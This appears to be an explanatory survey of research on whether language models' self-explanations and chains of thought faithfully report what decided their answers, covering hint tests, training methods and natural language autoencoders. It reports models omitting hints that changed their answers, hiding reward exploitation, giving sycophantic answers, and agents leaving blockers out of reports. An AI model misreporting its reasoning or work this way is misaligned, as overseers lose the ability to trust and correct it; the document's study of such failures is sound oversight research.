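Training a model on a score that rewards brevity may produce shorter explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a reward for each explanation. An explanation earned a point if it mentioned an inserted word that was influential or left out one that was not. Half the inserted words were influential, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn the point only half the time.

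Phi rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, but the explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the inserted word. Cheah and colleagues call this "risk-averse," because a short explanation is less likely to mention a harmless word by accident. They warn that shorter explanations may leave out context people need to oversee the model.

The increase in phi may also overstate the improvement. Before training, the researchers labeled which words were influential, and they didn't update the labels as the models changed. The models' answers may have drifted toward the old labels, which would raise phi without making the explanations more open.

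### What the word test misses

The test changes only one word at a time, and only adjectives and adverbs. If a question already contains a good enough reason for the answer, adding a second may not change the answer. The test then misses the second reason, even if the model relies on both. The comprehensiveness test has the same problem with redundant facts.

The test also looks only for the inserted word and its grammatical variants, so it misses synonyms and counts "the word 'greyish' is irrelevant" as a mention. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes whole concepts in a question instead of single words, and compares each concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanations imply that it mattered.

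Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked whether several faithfulness tests can identify a faithful explanation. They altered a model's knowledge in two ways to produce versions that gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, both answered that Rihanna is not a singer, but one had been altered to identify her as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. A good test should score each version's own reason higher than the other version's reason.

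Guessing would get this right half the time. The older word-insertion test was right less than half the time on each of four tasks, probably because its yes-or-no score rated both explanations the same, which Zaman and Srivastava count as a failure. They didn't test phi, which wouldn't fit their method because it describes a whole set of explanations, not a single one. For the same reason, a bank couldn't use phi to check the explanation it is about to send to one applicant.

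The questions were also fairly easy. Siegel and colleagues point out that if there is one natural way to solve a problem, a model may use it but describe it only because people find that description plausible. Good results on common-sense questions therefore don't show that a model would reveal a reason people would object to.

### Adding detail until the explanation is sufficient

A round-trip check can test a single explanation by turning it back into whatever it describes and comparing the result with the original. Later research applies this check to a network's activations, but it is easier to follow with a formula.

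Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, used software that finds a formula to fit a set of data. They then looked for the least detailed explanation from which a language model could recover that formula. As in the search for a minimum sufficient reason, the program tries the smallest option first:

1. One language model, the explainer, describes the formula at the lowest level of detail.
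2. Another, the validator, tries to turn the description back into a formula. It gets up to two attempts.
3. The program calculates both formulas for 200 sets of inputs and finds the largest difference between their results.
4. If the difference is small enough, the program returns the explanation and stops.
5. Otherwise, it moves up one level of detail and starts again. If the highest level fails, it reports a failure.

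In symbols, the program accepts an explanation when

max |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ 0.02 × σ,

where f is the original formula, g is the recovered one, and σ is the standard deviation of the values the formula is meant to predict.

Suppose the formula is the invented lender's score, 3 × income + 2 × no default + 1 × long job. At a low level of detail, the explanation might be, "A high income, no past default and a long time in the same job all raise the score." The validator can't recover the weights from this. "Income counts most and job length least" is better, but the validator might still guess 5, 2 and 1. An applicant with only a high income would then get 5 points instead of 3, so the check fails. "Income is worth 3 points, no default 2 and a long job 1" passes, and more detail is unnecessary for this purpose.

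The researchers ran the procedure 250 times on formulas from five datasets. It succeeded 210 times, or 84%.

| Level | What the explainer has to describe | Runs that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The overall trend | 10 |
| 1 | Each term and the direction of its effect | 133 |
| 2 | The relative size of the effects | 33 |
| 3 | Curves and interactions between terms | 23 |
| 4 | The full formula, term by term | 11 |
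| – | No level succeeded | 40 |

More than half of all runs stopped at level 0 or 1, so most explanations didn't need the highest levels of detail. But the level is only the detail the researchers requested, and the explainer may have written more. Level 1 requires only directions, yet an explanation of a formula with several precise weights is unlikely to pass the check unless it includes the numbers in some form. The researchers didn't report the explanations' word counts.

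The success rate also varied by dataset, from 62% to 100%. It was lowest for a dataset with a complicated interaction that the fitting software only partly recovered. Mayrhuber and colleagues attribute the failures to formulas that were too complex for the language model to describe accurately at any level, and to formulas so odd that the only adequate explanation was the formula itself.

Chance also had a large effect on the level needed. For four of the five datasets, the level varied more between repeated attempts to explain the same formula than between formulas. A run that stopped at level 3 might have stopped at level 1 if repeated, so the explanation it found isn't necessarily the shortest possible.

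The validator isn't a good substitute for a human reader either. It was the same model as the explainer, Llama 3 8B, with different instructions, so it may have correctly interpreted phrasing that a person would find unclear. On its second attempt, it also had its earlier wrong formula and the size of the error, which a reader of the explanation would not have. The researchers plan to test the explanations on people.

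### A faithful account of an oversimplified formula

A round trip compares an explanation only with the formula it describes. It can't reveal whether that formula is a good description of the world. In one dataset, the researchers knew that the data came from

√[x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²].

The fitting software is biased toward simple formulas, and it always returned x₁x₂, which accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the data. "The result is the first factor multiplied by the second" is a short, faithful explanation of this formula. All 50 runs on the dataset succeeded, typically at level 1.

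However, the fitted formula leaves out x₀ and x₃. An expert who read the explanation might conclude that these factors have no effect, when they do. This information was lost before anyone wrote an explanation, so adding detail to the text would not bring it back.

In another dataset, the fitted formulas accounted for only 12% to 30% of the variation, yet 90% of the explanation runs succeeded. Mayrhuber and colleagues consider this a strength, because users should get an accurate description of a model even if the model is bad. That is reasonable as long as the explanation also includes how well the model fits the data.

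### Explaining in English when the question is in another language

Companies often shorten and translate at the same time. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who reports in Hindi that a payment has left their account but hasn't arrived. The English summary for the support team might be "transaction failed," which sounds plausible but leaves out that the money has left the customer's account.

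The researchers tested whether asking for an explanation in English affects its faithfulness. They gave two models questions in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Each model had to choose an answer, copy the phrases that supported it, and write a short explanation either in the language of the question or in English. The copied phrases always stayed in the original language, so the researchers could remove them from the question and see whether the answer changed.

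In all 24 combinations of task, language and model, switching the explanation to English made the answer less likely to depend on the copied phrases, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. The models' accuracy barely changed, so they apparently understood the questions equally well. The table shows some of the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the copied phrases match those in human explanations or annotations.

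| Task and language | Answer changed without the phrases: original language → English | Overlap: original language → English |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, Hindi | 57.9% → 10.1% | 0.197 → 0.243 |
| Fact-checking, Arabic | 63.4% → 24.0% | 0.206 → 0.251 |
| Fact-checking, Chinese | 93.1% → 50.0% | 0.255 → 0.198 |
| Logical inference, Bengali | 48.8% → 41.9% | 0.375 → 0.507 |
| Hate speech, Bengali | 66.8% → 61.3% | 0.359 → 0.280 |

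Overlap with human evidence rose in 12 of the 16 combinations for fact-checking and logical inference, but in only four of the eight for hate speech. On those first two tasks, then, the English versions often looked more plausible while being less faithful by this test. Overlap is only a stand-in for plausibility, but in a smaller sample it correlated fairly well (0.67) with people's ratings of how convincing the explanations were.

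In one example, a woman took an umbrella because it was raining. When Qwen explained its answer in Hindi, it copied both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella," and removing them changed the answer. Its English explanation sounded reasonable but copied only the phrase about the rain, and removing that phrase did not change the answer.

In this example the English version cited less evidence, but a longer explanation can also leave out important evidence. In a hate speech example, the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, copied a longer passage when it explained in English but left out the slur that had influenced its decision. A reader would have thought the reason was general hostility.

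The results don't prove that the English explanations were less faithful in every sense. Their copied phrases were more often enough on their own to preserve the answer, which is normally a strength in an explanation. Banerjee and colleagues take the combination to suggest that the models chose phrases that made a tidy summary, whether or not the answer depended on them. It could also mean that the questions contained several good reasons and the English explanations cited just one. The test also covers only the copied phrases, so it doesn't directly measure whether the sentences the models wrote were faithful.

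Banerjee and colleagues recommend that auditors check explanations in the language of the original question and treat an English version only as a summary. For the bank customer, the Hindi message would stay attached to the English note so that someone could still find out where the money went.

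## Do language models report what actually decided their answers?

Researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a leaked answer key or a user's mistaken opinion, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it. This is a harder test than checking whether a model reports that an extra adjective changed its answer, because people are more likely to object to an answer that relied on such a hint.

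### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added features to their prompts that favored one answer, such as an opinion attributed to an expert. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their chains of thought and gave other reasons instead.

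Later studies mostly follow the same steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this test on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

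The Anthropic researchers also found that training a model with rewards for its final answers made its reasoning somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon leveled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Mehta cites cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while demonstrably using them.

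### Repeating the test on newer models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, several from late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 exam questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints changed 20% to 45% of answers on average, depending on the model.

The models acknowledged the hints in about 70% of these cases, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of hint.

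| Kind of hint | What the model read | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this answer is right | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag containing the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access | Someone obtained this answer from a protected database | 79.4% |

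The sixth hint moved the chosen answer to the top of the list. It rarely changed the model's answer and added no text for the reasoning to refer to, so Young left it out of the comparison.

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that relied on social pressure. This may be because a stolen answer key is an obvious thing to mention, while deferring to a professor can seem sensible. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

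Differences between models were just as large. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9% of the hints that changed its answers, and Seed-1.6-Flash only 39.7%. Model size didn't predict this rate well, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 81.0% and 56.3%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its figure in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the two studies may have used different standards for counting a hint as acknowledged, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model had improved.

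Young's main figures come from another language model, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match. For the professor's opinion, this method gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the language model's judgments. So the models seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without making clear that the opinion had decided the answer. A reader who sees such a mention could easily conclude that the model had weighed the opinion and reached its own view.

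Young found no consistent link between a model's typical reasoning length and its acknowledgment rate. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-shortest reasoning, with a median of 951 tokens, and the second-highest acknowledgment rate. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest reasoning, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and ranked tenth for acknowledgment. This doesn't contradict the Anthropic result, because that result compared faithful and unfaithful reasoning from the same model.

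The models left the hint out of their final answers much more often than out of their reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

Young interprets this gap as models systematically suppressing what they have recognized. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask them to justify it, so some may simply have given a short reply. Either way, someone who read only the final answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

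### Explanations that help predict the model

Hint tests look for a particular failure. The prediction test for simulatability, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measures how much an explanation helps an observer. For example, an observer who knows that a model diagnosed heart disease in one patient might have to predict its answer for another who differs only in age. The paper defines the normalized simulatability gain as

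gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The division adjusts for the fact that an observer who already predicts well has less room to improve. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an increase of about 9.6 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so the gain is about 35%. A gain of 100% would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean they made predictions worse.

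The researchers tested 18 models on seven sets of real data, including medical records, staff records and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The related cases differed from the original in at most two respects. Five other language models acted as observers. The table shows some results, averaged over the observers. The last column gives the share of explanations that led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

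| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
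| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models produced explanations that helped. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage.

The gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes diagnoses but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle sounded reasonable, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the second choice wrongly.

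When models predicted people's income, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference. Most failures in that test seem to reflect difficulty in describing the factors that matter for the task, rather than misreporting the use of sensitive characteristics.

For the Qwen 3 models, observers made better predictions from the explanation written for the user, which averaged 135 words, than from the full chain of thought, which averaged 722. They may have found it harder to pick out the relevant points in the longer text. The models had also been told to name the important features only in the explanation.

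The gain also depends on the observer. Qwen3-32B, the weakest, improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. Without explanations, the observers too often predicted that a small change in the case would change the answer, and correcting this error accounted for some of the improvement.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider?

An explanation could help an observer without drawing on any special knowledge of the model. If a model predicts that a patient has heart disease, any doctor could suggest why, and the suggestion might help predict the model's other answers.

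To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a second model, from a different family, that had given the same answer. The second model had the question and the answer but no access to how the first model had reached its answer. The table shows the normalized gain from each kind of explanation.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
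|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage could come from a model rereading its own chain of thought, but Gemma 3 models, which don't write one before answering, also had an advantage.

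The table also shows that another model's explanation provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of what helped observers was information a capable outsider could have worked out from the question and the answer. The model's self-knowledge made a real but small contribution.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) altered yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Both people and models then predicted a model's answer to the new question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

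Explanations improved the accuracy of two language models that acted as judges, by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and about 15 for the stronger one. It made little difference whether the explanation was a chain of thought or a justification written after the answer. The size of the improvement also depended on how the researchers altered the question, so a single figure means little unless the reader knows which questions were used.

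The people in this study saw only explanations from GPT-4, now an old model. Hong and Roth also didn't compare self-explanations with another model's explanations, so their results show that the explanations were useful, but not that self-knowledge made them useful.

### How both bodies of evidence can be right

The hint experiments check for one known influence and consider only the cases in which it changed the answer, while the prediction experiments cover ordinary cases and count anything that helps the observer make the prediction.

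Suppose a language model assesses loan applications and usually refuses people with missed payments. Explanations that cite missed payments will help an observer predict many of its decisions. Now suppose the model refuses one applicant because of a note in the file that the branch manager expects a refusal, but again cites missed payments. This explanation fails the hint test because it leaves out the note, but it could still do well on the prediction test because the other files contain no such note.

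When a model has a low acknowledgment rate, the absence of a factor from its explanation is weak evidence that the factor didn't decide the answer, but the low rate doesn't mean that most of the model's explanations are false. Suppose a certain kind of note decides 30% of the cases in which it appears, and the model acknowledges it in a quarter of those cases and never mentions it otherwise. If an explanation doesn't mention the note, there is still a 24% chance that the note decided the case, only slightly below the original 30%. If the model acknowledged the note in 90% of the cases it decided, the chance would fall to 4%.

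Zaman and Srivastava argue that an omission can make reasoning incomplete without making it false, and they tested this idea on three small models. Like earlier researchers, they found that at least 80% of the chains of thought left out the hint that had changed the answer. In one of their other tests on these same cases, they replaced the whole chain of thought with "..." and checked whether the answer changed. In many settings it changed more than 20% of the time, so in those cases the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. They also found that a hint can affect the answer by changing which arguments the model writes down.

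Zaman and Srivastava next asked whether a model that omits a hint once would mention it on another attempt. They generated 128 responses to each question and used them to calculate the chance that a model would mention the hint at least once in a given number of attempts. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it within 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markers. The researchers conclude that omitting the professor's opinion is mostly incompleteness, since the model can evidently put that influence into words.

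This is reasonable evidence about what a model can report, but it's less reassuring for users, who normally get one explanation. If a model mentioned a hint in one response out of eight, 16 attempts would include at least one mention about 88% of the time, but a user who asked once would see it only one time in eight.

Researchers also disagree about whether hint tests will remain useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that the tests depend on models being swayed by hints, a weakness that is disappearing as models improve. A model that ignores the hint has no influence to acknowledge. But in Young's experiment, hints still changed at least a fifth of answers on average for every model, so downloadable models still had this weakness in early 2026.

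The prediction experiments are limited too, because they gave the models no obvious reason to misreport anything. Good results on heart disease and diabetes can't show what a model would write if it had exploited a flaw in its task and would lose a reward by admitting it.

### Training models to admit what influenced them

If observers can measure how well reasoning predicts a model's behavior, developers can train for it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this in repeated rounds:

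1. The model answers a question that contains a hint, and the same question without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the first answer and its reasoning, then predicts the answer to the version without the hint.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state the influence openly. It gets up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
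5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

The method doesn't discourage a model from following hints. It rewards the model for admitting when a hint changed its answer and for not claiming an influence that wasn't there. Hase and Potts score both with

√[hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)].

These are the two rates from the word-insertion test, applied to the hints that the simulator classifies as influential after reading the reasoning. A model that described every hint as influential would score zero.

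For GPT-OSS-120B, this score rose by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the hit rate rose from 12% to 87%, while the false-alarm rate stayed below 3%. The model also improved on other sets of questions and on kinds of hints that the researchers had kept out of training.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut their husband had said he was saving for the morning, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model answered "no" and reasoned that eating the donut was a minor matter. After training, it still answered "no," but first wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it was adjusting its response to fit the user's view. The answer is just as sycophantic, but the user can now see why the model gave it.

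Asking for honesty worked less well than training. Hase and Potts told one model to account for its reasoning exhaustively, gave it a definition of faithfulness, and described the test it would face. Describing the test helped noticeably, but training beat the best instructions by 25 points. Allowing GPT-OSS-120B more reasoning made almost no difference.

More faithful reasoning didn't have to be longer. Its average length fell from 137 words to 133 with rewriting, but grew to 187 when the researchers rewarded the best of several attempts without rewriting any. Training on the word-insertion test had made explanations shorter, so the change in length seems to depend more on the training method than on faithfulness.

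The gains were much smaller for related questions without hints, where the simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four sets of these questions, it rose because the model's answers became more consistent, not because its reasoning became more informative. Training on one kind of question, with or without hints, didn't improve results on the other.

The method also largely failed with hints against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. For the largest Qwen3 model, the score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an answer but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Hase and Potts point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation poorly. A developer who trained a model this way and tested it only on hints like those in training would overestimate how much the model reveals.

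### Comparing reports with known reasons

In most experiments, nobody knows exactly how much weight a model gives each fact. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by choosing those weights themselves.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each facing a different kind of choice. One, Macbeth, chose between condos. Each option had five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100. The character always preferred the option with the higher weighted total, calculated in the same way as the invented lender's score. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The models learned to choose much as the characters did. The weights the researchers estimated from the models' new choices had correlations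 of 0.84 and 0.87 with the original ones.

The researchers asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they would weigh each attribute, so the models couldn't look back at their earlier choices. They also couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and those that actually guided their choices, where 1 is a perfect match.

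| Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model that had learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

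So a language model can report real, detailed information about how it decides, even when no text it has read contains that information. Before practice, though, the reports were only a rough guide. The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the real ones, so they accounted for less than a third of the variation.

Practice also improved the models' reports about 100 kinds of choice they hadn't been trained on. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging, because most of what people want to know about a model isn't something a researcher put there. But it is also harder to interpret, because the weights in these choices were no longer random, so a model could have improved partly by getting better at guessing which preferences are normal.

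The researchers don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to make certain choices may also have taught the models to describe those choices correctly. The experiment covered only decisions that add up weighted attributes, and it asked directly about five named attributes, whereas explaining a real decision requires first identifying which attributes mattered. A model may be able to report an influence when asked but not mention it unprompted.

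### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Many users never see a chain of thought. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users a summary of the reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the reasoning itself. OpenAI and Google also gave only summaries to developers building on their models, so those developers couldn't check a summary against the original.

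There are good reasons to summarize. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine heavy users of reasoning models and asked them to find mistakes in a chain of thought. Several complained that it was too long and had no summary. They also struggled to connect conclusions with their premises when the model went back and corrected itself. But Chen and colleagues warn that a summary can remove context a reader needs to check the reasoning.

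A reason that influenced the model's answer can be left out of the chain of thought, or it can appear there and be left out of the summary. If the chain of thought mentions a hint 70% of the time and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions, a user who reads the summary learns of the hint in 56% of cases. A summary can also be faithful to a chain of thought that was itself misleading.

For the same reason, a company that wants to shorten reasoning safely should apply the prediction test to the summary, as well as checking that it covers the main argument. A professor's opinion may take up one sentence in several pages and still have decided the answer, so the test should check whether a reader of the summary can still tell what the model would have answered without that opinion.

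### What agents leave out of their reports

The gap between what a system does and what it reports is widest for agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, searching files and using other tools. An agent may take hundreds of steps and then describe them in a paragraph. The user wants a short report but also needs to know about anything that went wrong.

Suppose a bank asks an agent to count loan refusals across three branches, and one branch's file is missing. The agent counts the other two and reports, "I found 412 refusals and saved the results." The report is literally true, but the bank will assume the figure covers all three branches.

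OpenAI found a similar problem in its own models in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception," but an omission alone can't show that a model intended to mislead. A model that has learned to write brief, positive reports could leave out the same information.

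This happened even though OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, has listed honesty and transparency among five main values since October 2026.

Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Instructions may work better here than in the hint experiments because the task is easier. When a file is missing, the agent gets an error message and only has to repeat it. To report that a professor's opinion changed its answer, a model needs information about what it would have answered without that opinion.

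An agent's report of what it did is also easier to check than the reasons it gives. The software that runs the agent can log every file it opened and every command that failed. A second program could compare the report with this log and add any unmentioned failure that affected the result. In the bank's case, it would add one sentence: "The file for the third branch was missing, so the total doesn't include it."

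## Can a network's internal states be put into words and back?

A log can show which files an agent opened and which commands failed, but not why its report left out a failure. Asking the agent would only produce another self-explanation. Researchers can instead try to translate the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, into words.

### Numbers without a vocabulary

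A single activation can contain thousands of numbers, which can't simply be labeled one by one. One hypothesis for why, described by Šekrst and Geld (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, is that a network tracks more features, such as names, topics and grammatical patterns, than an activation has numbers. The features would therefore overlap, and each number would play a part in many of them.

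One earlier method breaks an activation into a few patterns from a large dictionary that a program has learned. A person or a language model then reads the texts in which a pattern is strongest and gives it a label, such as "Texas." This takes a lot of work, and a label can fit those texts without capturing what the pattern does in the network.

Another method trains a language model to answer questions about activations. One example is the Activation Oracle, described in Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Its developers have to train it on questions whose answers they already know, such as what a hidden instruction told the model to do. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained similar models for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and found that simple rewordings of the question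 raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. Asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one model invented an unrelated reason about making a brand name memorable.

### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main proposal, the natural language autoencoder, needs no questions or known answers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Here the input is a network's activations and the code is English text, which allows the same kind of round-trip check as turning a formula into words and back.

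The method uses three copies of the same language model:

- **The target model** is the one the researchers want to explain. It stays unchanged.
- **The verbalizer** turns one of the target model's activations into text.
- **The reconstructor** turns the text back into an activation.

The researchers prompt the verbalizer to describe a list of numbers, and the prompt contains a placeholder. They insert the activation, multiplied by a constant, at the placeholder, where the numbers representing a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

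The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the model that ends at the layer the activation came from. It processes only the text, and a learned formula converts its final state into an estimate of the original activation.

Training aims to minimize the average squared error,

average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. To calculate the error for one activation, the program subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up.

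The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (error of the reconstructions) / (error from always guessing the average activation).

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A fraction of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect.

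Training has two stages. The first is needed because an untrained verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text cut off at random points and summarizes what a language model might be "thinking" at each cutoff. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the target model's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage usually brings the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

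The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer describes an activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild it from the description, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when the error is smaller. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. After this stage, the autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance, using fewer than 500 tokens of text per activation.

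The reward doesn't require the text to be readable, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could score well by using a private code. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it learned in the first stage. In early experiments without the summaries used in that stage, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

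However, the summaries are only one model's guesses about what another might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases.

### A rhyme and a wrong tool result

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The verbalizer's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

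They tested this by editing the text:

1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse," "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese."
2. The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited text into activations.
3. They subtracted the first activation from the second to get a difference, Δ, that represents the edit.
4. They added this difference to the target model's own activation at the end of the first line, and let the model finish the couplet.

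The new activation was

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model no longer rhymed with "rabbit," and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat." The text had evidently picked up something that affected the rhyme, but the edit did not give the model a fully coherent new plan.

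In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have assumed the number came from the tool.

The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had computed 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers confirmed this with a separate method that traces how features contribute to an answer. A feature for "ends in 91" became active while the model processed the problem, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's reply.

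The texts also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. The evidence for this is weaker because the tracing confirmed where the number came from but not whether the model intended to mislead.

Verbalizers can also help researchers find explanations they had not thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, with questions translated into English and answers left in the original language.

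### What shortening the text costs

Researchers can use a natural language autoencoder to measure how much information an explanation loses when edited. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the verbalizer's texts and checked how well the reconstructor still rebuilt the activations. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made little difference. Condensing a text to two or three sentences made the reconstructions much worse, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions.

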